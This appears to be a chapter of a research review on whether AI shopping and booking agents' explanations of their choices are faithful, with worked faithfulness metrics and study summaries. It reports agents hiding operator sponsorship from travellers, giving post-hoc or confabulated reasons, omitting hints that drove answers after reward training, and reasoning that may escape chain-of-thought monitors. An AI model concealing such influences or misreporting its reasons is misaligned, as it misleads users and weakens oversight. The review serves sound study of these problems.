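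Buecheler and colleagues also warn that an order effect can look like indifference. If two products are each listed first in half the trials, an agent that always takes the first option will choose each product half the time. A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that the agent had no preference, even though order determined every choice.

Trade reports from November 2026 suggest that unexpected factors still drive agents' choices. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, though Claude Opus never did. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models chose from the same 20 products 1,980 times and each had a different favourite, so even models from one company may need separate tests.

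Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports an experiment on eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma at McGill University. Agents chose the lowest unit price less often when their instructions were vague and inspecting a product's details carried an artificial cost. If an agent calls a product the best value without having opened the rival products' details, it has no grounds for the comparison. A user could detect this without an experiment, because the trajectory shows which details the agent opened.

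### Sponsorship and silence

In the experiments so far, the page influenced the agent. A company that operates an agent can also influence it through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. This has become a practical concern because companies have begun to put advertising into chatbots. OpenAI, for example, started testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026.

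Wu and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Washington, gave 23 models a system prompt that mentioned sponsorship and asked them to help a traveller choose a flight. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), 15 of them favoured the costlier sponsored flight more than half the time. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with 12 models, 10 of which anyone can download and run.

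In their version, the system prompt made the model a travel assistant for a booking site with three sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while a flight with another airline on a comparable schedule cost $500 to $700. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 45% of the time. The software picked the sponsors at random, so a general preference for particular airlines can't explain this. Since the schedules were similar, it is hard to see what besides the sponsorship could have favoured a flight at twice the price.

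This seems to contradict ACES, where agents avoided products with a "Sponsored" tag. Columbia Business School's summary of the results suggests that agents sometimes discount advertisements in favour of apparent endorsements such as "Overall Pick". Agents probably respond differently because the messages come from different sources. A tag on a shop's page shows that a seller has paid for attention, while a system prompt comes from the operator, whose instructions the model has learned to follow. An agent could truthfully say that it avoids sponsored listings on the web and still promote its own operator's sponsors.

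In a second experiment, on disclosure, the traveller asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-4o brought up the sponsored alternative anyway in 79% of trials, and in 71% of those, or more than half of all trials, it failed to make the sponsorship clear. When the ten downloadable models raised the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 72% of the time on average.

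An early mistake by Maier and colleagues showed that models often mentioned the sponsorship in their reasoning but left it out of their messages to the traveller. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship, and at first they let it see the reasoning as well as the message. It found concealment in only 3% of cases. The reasoning often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as disclosure even when the message didn't mention the sponsorship. After the researchers removed the reasoning from what the judge saw, concealment rates for individual models ranged from 55% to 96%.

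This looks like concealment rather than confabulation, because the relevant fact was in the model's working text and didn't reach the user.

Even if a model repeats a phrase from its instructions, that phrase may not have determined its recommendation. Random assignment shows that sponsorship mattered on average, but some of the models might have mentioned the expensive flight only to offer an alternative. To find out whether sponsorship caused a particular recommendation, a tester would have to remove the sponsorship from the system prompt and run the same request many times.

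An operator could require the agent to name its sponsors, since their names are in the prompt. An operator could also require it to mention that a hotel was first in the list, but the agent might be unable to tell whether this affected its choice. Users can reduce the influence of sponsorship themselves. When the traveller asked for a neutral comparison table first, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 1% of the time instead of 47%.

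A recent case looks more like confabulation. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that an investor named Matt Smith found his shopping agent had ordered four 18-egg cartons. When he asked why, the agent replied, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4." It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list. Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, and the agent answered that it had added the eggs "without any reason".

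The first reply was the best grounded of the three, because it described what the agent's records contained. The second, that the agent had misread a line, was a plausible guess that turned out to be wrong. The final answer, though it sounds like a confession, had no more evidence behind it than the guess. Another item on the list or an earlier order may have led the agent to put 72 eggs in the cart. Smith could have looked for the cause by giving the agent the same photo several times, covering a different item each time, and counting the eggs it added.

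## How can one test whether a model's explanation is faithful?

Covering one item at a time on Matt Smith's shopping list might reveal why his agent ordered 72 eggs. To test the agent's explanation too, one has to compare the causes it cites with the causes the edits reveal. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness this way. Researchers edit the input, then check whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the edit. The explanation should mention the edit if, and only if, the decision changed.

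### Planted cues

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions containing a cue that pointed to one answer. In one version, the correct option in all the worked examples was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. The models wrote out their reasoning and then answered. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of reasoning problem. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

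In a simpler example inspired by this work, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits but never gender.

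These tests resemble Nisbett and Wilson's detergent study, in which word pairs prompted students' answers but the students gave other reasons for them. The tests are good at detecting when an explanation omits a cue, but only if the researcher already suspects that cue. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) warns that good results with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions. It cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

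### Walk the Talk

Matton and colleagues' method tests every factor in a question, so it can also catch explanations that credit something irrelevant. It has five steps:

1. A helper model lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages, with the current value of each and some plausible alternatives.
2. The helper rewrites the question, replacing or deleting one concept and leaving the rest alone.
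3. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version from the model they are testing, and estimate how far each edit shifts its answers.
4. The helper reads the explanations and judges which concepts each one implies were influential.
5. The researchers correlate the sizes of the effects with the rates at which explanations cite them.

The causal effect of a concept C in question x is the average shift across its n alternative values:

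CE(x, C) = (1/n) × Σ D(P(answer | x with C changed) ‖ P(answer | x))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over every possible answer y. The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the probability that an explanation implies C mattered, averaged over the original question and the edited ones. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

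F(x) = correlation of CE(x, C) and EE(x, C)

A question may have only a few concepts, which makes a correlation calculated from that question alone unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to all the questions together, assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as social identity, have effects of similar size.

They tested three models on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

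| | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .75 | .50 |
| GPT-4o | .56 | .34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .62 | .30 |

The oldest model scored highest on both, but the estimates are too uncertain for a firm ranking. On the bias questions, for instance, the 90% interval is .42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and .24 to .86 for GPT-4o.

The individual questions are more informative. In one, a low-income man asks for help with measurements at a bake sale while a rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked who is incompetent. All three models almost always answered that they couldn't tell. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answer (0.03), and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64). When the wealth information was deleted, GPT-4o often picked the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues attribute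 this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid answers that could reflect a stereotype. The caution was reasonable, but the explanation gave only the question's ambiguity as the reason.

GPT-3.5 scored .72 on the same question even though wealth had a sizeable effect on its answers and its explanations mentioned wealth only 2% of the time. It scored well because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which affected its answers even more. It was also more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was the rich one, a bias its explanations didn't mention.

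### The hotel booking in numbers

The same method works for the Lisbon hotels. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the Alder is still listed first and still offers free cancellation, but now also has a gym and costs $5 less than its rivals. A tester runs the task 200 times, and the agent books the Alder 180 times and the Birch and the Cedar 10 times each.

The tester then makes four edits separately and runs each edited page 200 times. The edits swap the Alder and the Birch in the list, make the Alder non-refundable, raise its price by $20, and delete its gym. After the swap, the agent books the Alder 60 times, the Birch 130 times and the Cedar 10 times. In Matton and colleagues' terms, the effect of this edit is:

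0.30 × ln(0.30/0.90) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.05) = 1.34

If the agent had never booked the Birch in the original runs, the formula would divide by zero. A small test can avoid this by using the change in the Alder's share of bookings, which is 60 percentage points here. With 200 runs per page, the margin of error on such a change is at most about 10 points.

The next table shows results for this agent (A) and a second agent (B), which also books the Alder 90% of the time on the original page. "Cited" is the share of rationales on the original page that give the factor as a reason.

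| | A: effect in points | A: cited | B: effect in points | B: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List order | 60 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Free cancellation | 40 | 80% | 0 | 60% |
| Price | 20 | 40% | 80 | 40% |
| Gym | 0 | 0% | 40 | 20% |

Each column averages 30. To get the correlation for agent A, the tester subtracts 30 from every figure, multiplies the results across each row and adds them up, which gives 400. Dividing by the square root of the two columns' summed squares gives the score:

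F = 400 / √(2,000 × 4,400) = 0.13

Agent B also scores 0.13. It mentions all its drivers at least sometimes, but the reason it gives most often, cancellation, made no difference to its choices. Agent A, by contrast, never mentions its largest driver, the order of the list. A traveller using agent A could therefore get better bookings by shuffling the list. Shuffling would not help with agent B, but the traveller should disregard what it writes about cancellation.

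A perfect score can also mislead, because a correlation does not measure the overall level of the figures. If agent A had cited list order in 6% of its rationales, cancellation in 4%, price in 2% and the gym in none, it would have scored 1, even though 94% of its rationales would have omitted list order, the factor with the largest effect on its choices. Anyone who publishes such a score should therefore also publish the figures behind it.

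### Financial advisers, safety checks and shopping

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran a test close to product choice. Eight models and settings, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, matched 100 fictitious clients with one of 13 financial advisers. Each client had 18 features, such as age and financial goals, and the models had to name the three that had most influenced their choice. Pawar and colleagues gave each feature two scores:

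- Necessity: the share of trials in which the model picks a different adviser after only that feature changes.
- Sufficiency: the share of trials in which it picks the same adviser when it sees that feature and the other 17 are marked unknown.

The order in which models ranked their three features correlated only .35 with either score. In 58% of responses, at least one unnamed feature scored higher than the lowest-scoring named one. This comparison is strict, because it uses the highest-scoring of 15 unnamed features, each tested in three trials. On average, the three named features scored about the same for necessity as the three highest-scoring unnamed ones (.58 and .56).

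Across all the clients, though, the features that models named most often were also the ones that mattered most, with a correlation of .90 for necessity. The explanations therefore tracked what generally drives the choice of an adviser much better than what drove it for a particular client, as they would if they came from a causal theory.

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) found both kinds of error in models' explanations of whether they checked safety evidence before launching a system. GPT-5.5, o3 and two Claude models usually explained their decisions by weighing downsides against likely benefits. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failure lost 150. If every problem led to a failure, launching without checking would earn 75 points on average at a 10% chance of a problem and lose 75 at a 70% chance. Yet raising the probability from 10%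 to 70% changed no model's rate of checking by more than 21 percentage points, although the models often cited probability. They seldom mentioned how the evidence was presented, though this could change close decisions.

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested agents that buy clothes and book hotels by changing one factor at a time. They mainly studied when an agent should buy without asking, but they also required each agent to record whether the product information settled the user's concern, such as how a shoe fits. Some models bought the product even after recording that the information was missing. So an agent's statement can describe the page correctly and still have little to do with what the agent does.

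Some comparisons of this kind don't test faithfulness. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) examines the features that language models cite when recommending products a customer might buy again, such as how recently the customer bought them. It checks whether those features matter in other recommendation systems trained on purchase data. A match shows that the feature is a good reason for the recommendation, but the model that cited it may have based its choice on something else.

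### Drivers nobody thought to list

All these tests depend on which factors the tester includes. If the tester leaves out list order, as the judge in Cherep and colleagues' analysis did, the tests can't detect that an agent chose by order.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically looks for factors that significantly change a model's decisions but that its explanations don't cite as a reason. A language model proposes the factors to test. In tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, the software found known biases, such as those based on gender and race, and unexpected ones, such as those based on fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

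Karvonen and colleagues start from odd behaviour instead. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for something unexpected. An AI investigator then tests possible causes by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses, giving the wrong range for a random number. After the investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 responses. Each CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars. A similar system could look for odd purchases, such as a more expensive hotel with worse reviews, and search the page for the cause.

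Looking inside the model is not yet an easy substitute. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activity and asked it which edits would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the transcript alone.

### What can repeated runs say about one purchase?

A traveller usually wants to know about one booking. But nobody can observe what the agent would have done in that same run had the list been ordered differently, because a new run also brings new randomness. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

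Repeated runs do limit how many of the bookings could have depended on the order. Agent A booked the Alder in 90 of every 100 runs in the original order and in 30 of every 100 after the swap. At least 60 of the original 90 bookings must therefore have depended on the order. At most 70 can have, since only 70 runs ended in a different booking after the swap. So order decided between 67% and 78% of agent A's bookings of the Alder, but the tester can't tell which ones.

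Running a task once with the options in each order still gives a rough check. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, asked models to compare a car they had recommended with one from an online forum, then asked again with the order reversed. In 26% of trials, Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, picked whichever car came first both times. If it cited the same quality for its choice in both answers, that quality can hardly explain why it switched.

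Results also vary with the agent's early clicks. In 46% of the test situations in *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, the attribute the user requires appears only on detail pages that the agent has to open. Suppose an agent opens the Cedar's details in 20% of runs, and changing the cancellation terms there makes it switch to the Cedar in half of those. The effect is 50 points when the agent reads the terms but only 10 points overall. The tester should report both figures, using the trajectory to identify the runs in which the agent opened the details. In the other 80% of runs, the agent never read the Cedar's terms, so a rationale that compares them with the Alder's has no basis.

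### Reasons that back each other up

Changing one factor at a time can also miss real causes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing because they have too much money and already own a suitable home. Either fact alone is enough to bar them. A model explained, correctly, that their assets were over the limit. But if they spend down their assets and apply again, they will still be refused because of the home.

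The assets therefore score zero for necessity but are fully sufficient. Such cases are common where rules overlap. In a simplified version of the housing rules, 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations of circumstances that lead to refusal include two or more reasons for it. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on seven sets of rules and found that checking whether the cited reason was correct did no better than chance at identifying which explanations would help someone get a different result.

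Two older measures disagree about such explanations. If R is the set of factors that an explanation cites, they are:

- Sufficiency = P(choice | whole page) − P(choice | only R)
- Comprehensiveness = P(choice | whole page) − P(choice | page without R)

A faithful explanation should score low on sufficiency and high on comprehensiveness. Suppose the Alder's free cancellation and its low price would each be enough for the agent to book it, but the agent cites only free cancellation. The agent books the Alder 90% of the time when it sees the whole page and 88% of the time when it sees only the cancellation terms, so sufficiency is an excellent 0.02. When it sees everything except those terms, it still books the Alder 87% of the time because of the price, so comprehensiveness is a poor 0.03.

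Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the term "faithful" leaves some choices open, and that researchers should make those choices based on what the explanation is for. A traveller who wants a different hotel next time needs to know which changes, made together, would alter the booking. A traveller who only wants to confirm that the agent can choose a hotel by its cancellation terms would find a sufficiency measure more useful.

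One factor can also strengthen or weaken another's effect. Free cancellation had an effect of 40 points when the Alder was at the top of the list, but it might have almost none at the bottom. The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Four factors with two settings each need 16 pages, or 3,200 bookings at 200 runs per page, and ten factors need 1,024 pages. Allouah and colleagues avoided this by varying everything at random on each page and separating the effects statistically. A statistical model that only adds up separate effects still leaves out interactions between factors, so the tester has to include terms for the likely ones.

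### Edits that change too much or too little

An edit can have flaws that are easy to overlook. When Matton and colleagues' helper model removed a patient's gender from a medical question, it deleted the word "man" but left "he" in a later sentence. In another question, it removed the scan that had found a growth, but the question still asked what "this" growth was made of. The helper also sometimes listed overlapping concepts separately, such as a patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit, so neither could be changed without changing the other.

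Shimizu and colleagues found a similar problem with prices. Some of their agents declined to buy an unexplained bargain from a new seller with no ratings. They could have been reacting to the price or to the seller. In a follow-up with a normal price and an unrated seller, two Gemini 2.5 models bought only about a quarter of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. So for these models, the seller alone was often enough to prevent a purchase. An agent that had cited only the suspicious price would have given an incomplete reason, but no one could have known that from the first experiment.

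The size of the change also affects the result. Pawar and colleagues usually replaced a feature with a very different value, such as moving a client's age to the opposite end of the scale. Features scored lower for necessity when the new value was similar to the old one. A $2 increase in the Alder's price might make price look irrelevant, while a $200 increase might make it look like the only thing that matters. Allouah and colleagues chose changes large enough to affect purchases but too small to transform the market. For a traveller, the best changes to test are probably about as large as the real differences between hotels.

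Deleting information can also skew the test. An agent may treat a hotel with no stated cancellation policy as suspicious, which is a different reaction from disliking a non-refundable rate. For this reason, Pawar and colleagues preferred replacing information in client profiles to deleting it.

### What counts as citing a factor?

Even with perfect edits, someone has to decide which factors an explanation cites as reasons. "The Birch includes breakfast, but I chose the Alder for its free cancellation" mentions breakfast without giving it as a reason, yet a simple word search would count it. Matton and colleagues told their helper model to separate concepts that an explanation merely mentions from those it implies were influential.

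Judge models make mistakes, so researchers compare a sample of their verdicts with people's. In Tafveez's study, the judge's verdicts matched those of two human readers on 92% to 94% of the explanations for whether to check the evidence. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the software on 95%, but eight of the nine or so disagreements favoured the model under test. Errors in one direction are more worrying than random ones because running more trials doesn't average them out.

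Omissions are also ambiguous. An agent giving a one-sentence rationale may leave out the price for lack of room, without denying that it mattered. Pawar and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by asking for exactly three features from a fixed list, which also made the answers much more consistent from run to run. But a model that used only two features still has to name a third, and the test may then count it as a false reason.

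A test can measure what a reader learns from an explanation instead of counting mentions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes having an observer predict the model's answer to an edited question, once with the explanation and once without it. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. Someone who read agent A's usual rationale would probably expect it to book the Alder even after the swap, and would be wrong 70% of the time.

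But the result depends on which edits the tester chooses. If every edit changed the cancellation terms, the same rationale would look helpful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations improved predictions by both people and AI judges, but how much depended on the edited questions and on who was judging. Explanations also made people more confident in their predictions. With agent A, that confidence would be misplaced whenever the order of the list changed.

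## Does it matter whether an agent gives its reasons before or after it buys?

An explanation that an agent writes after booking a hotel can't have affected the booking. Reasons it writes beforehand can, because a language model uses the text it has already written as input for what it writes next, though many of them have no effect.

### How written reasoning can cause a choice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the steps. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which gives every possible next token a score. The software then picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random, favouring those with high scores. It adds that token to the text, and the cycle repeats.

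Suppose the agent writes "The traveller's plans may change, so free cancellation matters most" before it books. That sentence then becomes part of the model's input, just like the hotel listings. If it makes the model more likely to choose the Alder, it is one cause of the booking. It may have started as a guess about what travellers want, but the agent then acted on it, as Wilson and Schooler thought their jam tasters had done.

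But the listings are in the input too, so the model may choose the Alder directly from them, in which case the sentence about cancellation makes no difference to the choice. This is more likely when the task is easy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school maths, cites two results that help to explain why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculated a limit on how much step-by-step work a model can do without writing it down, and Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning.

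The reasoning an agent writes before it buys may have little to do with a simple purchase, because models, like people, can probably make easy choices without writing anything down. A person needs paper to multiply two large numbers, but not to choose between three hotels. The agent's reasoning is more likely to matter when it has to compare 40 flights with different baggage fees.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

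Researchers test whether reasoning matters by editing it and letting the model continue from the edited version. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed several of these tests. Applied to the hotel agent, they would work like this:

- Cut the reasoning short and make the agent book immediately. If it books the Alder just as often with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning isn't affecting the choice.
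- Insert a mistake, such as "the Alder is non-refundable", and let the agent carry on. If the reasoning matters, the agent should book the Alder less often.
- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If this changes the booking, the exact wording may be carrying information that a reader can't see.

In the rewording test, the model reached its original answer more often when Lanham and colleagues supplied more of its original reasoning in reworded form. The information therefore seems to have been mostly in the meaning of the text, not in a hidden code.

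The other two tests were less reassuring. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that models needed relatively little of their ordinary written reasoning to reach their final answers. They relied on it much more when they split a question into smaller ones and answered each separately, and corrupting it then changed the final answer much more often.

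*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a newer version of the test to find which part of the reasoning matters most. It corrupts one step at a time, deletes everything after it, and measures the effect. It calls the point of greatest influence the "reasoning horizon". If an agent's horizon came early, a long final paragraph praising the Alder might have had little effect on the booking.

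These tests can underestimate how much a careful agent's reasoning matters. If the agent reads the false sentence "the Alder is non-refundable", checks it against the listing and books the Alder anyway, the reasoning will appear not to have mattered, though it may have mattered a great deal, since the agent checked it.

Tests that corrupt the agent's reasoning can also make a misleading rationale look good. Suppose the agent writes at length about free cancellation only because the Alder was at the top of the list, and then books the Alder because of what it wrote. Corrupting the reasoning would change the booking, since the reasoning did lead to the choice. But the reasoning never mentions list order, which is why the agent wrote it. To detect this, a tester also has to rearrange the list and see whether both the reasoning and the booking change.

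### What the reasoning leaves out

The best-known figures on such omissions come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers tested reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

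That is still far more often than in Turpin and colleagues' tests two years earlier, though some of the cues were different. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers trained a model on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned full marks. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded the model's answers whether or not it explained how it got them.

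Reasoning can also fail to match an answer when nobody plants a hint. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that models often reached correct answers through invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. If a calculation contains a real error but the answer is right, the model probably didn't get the answer by following the written steps.

The reasoning can still be useful. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. For example, the flight assistants that Maier and colleagues tested often mentioned the sponsorship in their reasoning but not in their messages to the traveller.

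A reader can therefore learn more from what the reasoning includes than from what it leaves out, as Ericsson and Simon thought was true of people thinking aloud. An agent that writes "this one is tagged as a best seller, which is reassuring" has at least registered the tag, but the tag may have determined the purchase even if the agent never mentions it.

Shoppers often can't read the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, found in May 2026 that OpenAI showed its customers summaries of a model's reasoning rather than the full text. Anthropic offered the full text or a summary for some models, but omitted the reasoning by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A summary can leave out a detail that influenced the choice, even if the original reasoning included it.

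### Reasoning that never gets written down

Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how this ability develops in models at OpenAI. They found that it improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

Perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

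Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. Companies work hard to reduce perplexity, because models that predict text well tend to be more capable in general. Some changes to a model's design also help it reason without writing.

Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They call their measures imperfect proxies, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for this link and urges other companies to publish their figures.

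A separate question is whether models can control what their reasoning shows. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that they were surprisingly bad at it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with more training after the initial stage and with more time to think. Wang, Low and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase this control, as can training on text written by other models. The effect of later training therefore seems to depend on the details of that training.

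For shopping agents, the bigger concern is probably reasoning they don't write down. An agent can give an incomplete rationale without hiding anything. If it can compare three hotels without writing out the comparison, the rationale it writes may be a summary of what travellers usually care about.

Developers may be able to counter this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes a model's reasoning more informative about what the model goes on to do, without rewarding the model for mentioning any particular behaviour. The method made models' behaviour easier to predict on three safety benchmarks and increased how often their reasoning affected the outcome. Nobody seems to have tried it on purchases yet.

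### Does more reasoning protect an agent from nudges?

The grocery experiment by Halimeh and colleagues shows that reasoning can change what an agent buys. They ran half the agents with reasoning off and half with it set to high. The table gives the share of choices that went to the nudged product. Without a nudge, that share was about 50% at either setting.

| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
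| Preselected product, all six models | 92% | 86% |
| Preselected product, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Satisfaction label, all six models | 96% | 98% |
| Satisfaction label, GPT-5.4-mini | 91% | 99% |

More reasoning made agents less likely to keep a preselected product but slightly more likely to buy the one with the satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps an agent override a default, whereas a label gives the agent something to think about. The larger models accounted for most of the weaker effect of defaults, and the smaller models for most of the stronger effect of labels. They hadn't predicted this pattern and call it tentative.

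The Gemini 3.5 Flash result means that the same rationale can be misleading at one reasoning setting and fair at the other. Suppose the agent keeps the preselected bread and writes that it chose that bread for its ingredients. With reasoning off, preselection had a large effect on the model's choices, and the rationale leaves this out. With high reasoning, the model chose the preselected product about half the time, as expected by chance, so there may be no effect to mention. Even then, the agent might not have chosen the bread for its ingredients.

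The experiment can't show which sentences made the difference, because increasing the amount of reasoning changes everything the model writes before it acts, and Halimeh and colleagues didn't edit individual statements. An agent might reason at length about milk, buy the milk with the label, and still give an inaccurate account of why.

### Notes that outlast the page

An agent's notes are often more likely than its general reasoning to drive its choice, because the agent may have no other way to remember a page. In Cherep and colleagues' set-up, the model doesn't see earlier pages again unless it goes back to them.

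In their headset example, only the agent's notes mentioned that the headset couldn't be returned. Once the agent had switched tabs, the returns policy could affect its choice only through that note, unless the agent reopened the page. If the agent had wrongly noted "free returns", it would have compared the products on that basis.

To find out whether the note mattered, a tester could change it to "free returns" after the agent has left the page, and see whether the agent buys the headset more often.

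Editing notes can also show how a position effect works. Suppose an agent books the Alder in 90% of runs when it opens that hotel's page first, and in 30% when it opens it last. One explanation is that it takes fuller notes on the first page it reads. To test this, the tester lets the agent open the Alder first, but swaps its notes and reasoning for those from a run in which it opened the Alder last. If it now books the Alder 45% of the time, the effect breaks down as follows (the figures are invented):

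- Total effect of reading order = 90 − 30 = 60 points
- Effect through the notes and reasoning = 90 − 45 = 45 points
- Effect by other routes = 45 − 30 = 15 points

In this example, reading order affects the choice mostly through the notes the agent wrote. Newell and Shanks would call the notes an immediate cause and the reading order a remote one. "My notes on the Alder were the most favourable" would be a true explanation, but the traveller would also want to know that a different reading order would have produced different notes.

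### Explaining a choice found in the record

If the traveller asks after the purchase why the agent booked the Alder, the model reads a record that now includes the booking and the question, and writes an answer that fits. Shkolnikov used a guessing game to test how far such answers can be trusted in two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

Shkolnikov told each model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE", then later asked which option it had chosen. Up to that question, the text and the model's internal state were identical in every run, so any secret choice would have been the same too. Yet the models' answers were spread across all ten options.

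The results were very different when the record contained a choice. When the instructions said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9%. In another version, Shkolnikov had the software draw an option at random from the model's scores and left that option in the conversation. The model's later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

When Shkolnikov asked the model why it had chosen an option, it justified whichever one the draw had put in the record. Shkolnikov calls this a possible confabulation, since the model may have produced the reason only after the choice.

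In a further test, the instructions said that the model had chosen option 8 because the number was even. When asked, the model repeated that reason. This is encouraging in one way, because a model can pass on a reason that is already in its record. But the record was false, since the model hadn't chosen option 8 for that or any other reason. An explanation written afterwards can be no more reliable than the record it draws on, unless the model has some other source of information about its choice.

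Random selection also makes the traveller's question harder to answer. Suppose the model's scores give the Birch a 60% chance and the Alder a 40% chance, and the draw selects the Alder. In the next run, with the same text and scores, it selects the Birch. The agent can give a sensible reason for either booking, but chance, not that reason, explains why it booked one hotel instead of the other. Free cancellation may still explain why the Alder had a 40% chance rather than 10%.

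A random draw can produce an answer that the model rates as less likely. In another experiment, Shkolnikov asked the models yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. The usual software settings often ruled out the less likely answer. Where they didn't, about one answer in five was false, even though the models had generally given the true answer a higher probability. An agent could likewise book its second-ranked hotel by chance and then explain why that hotel was the best.

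Reasons written before the booking can have the same weakness. If the agent's reasoning begins "The Alder looks best" and then lists the Alder's advantages, the model wrote the list after committing to a choice. In one of his experiments, Shkolnikov handled this by cutting each piece of reasoning just before the first sentence that committed the model to an answer. A reader can make a similar check by looking at whether an agent names its favourite before or after it compares the options.

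### Telling a model that it chose something else

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a choice blindness experiment on 15 language models. Each model read two chatbot replies, picked the better one and explained why. The experimenter then told the model it had picked the other reply, for instance by saying "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had picked B, and asked it to explain what made that reply stronger.

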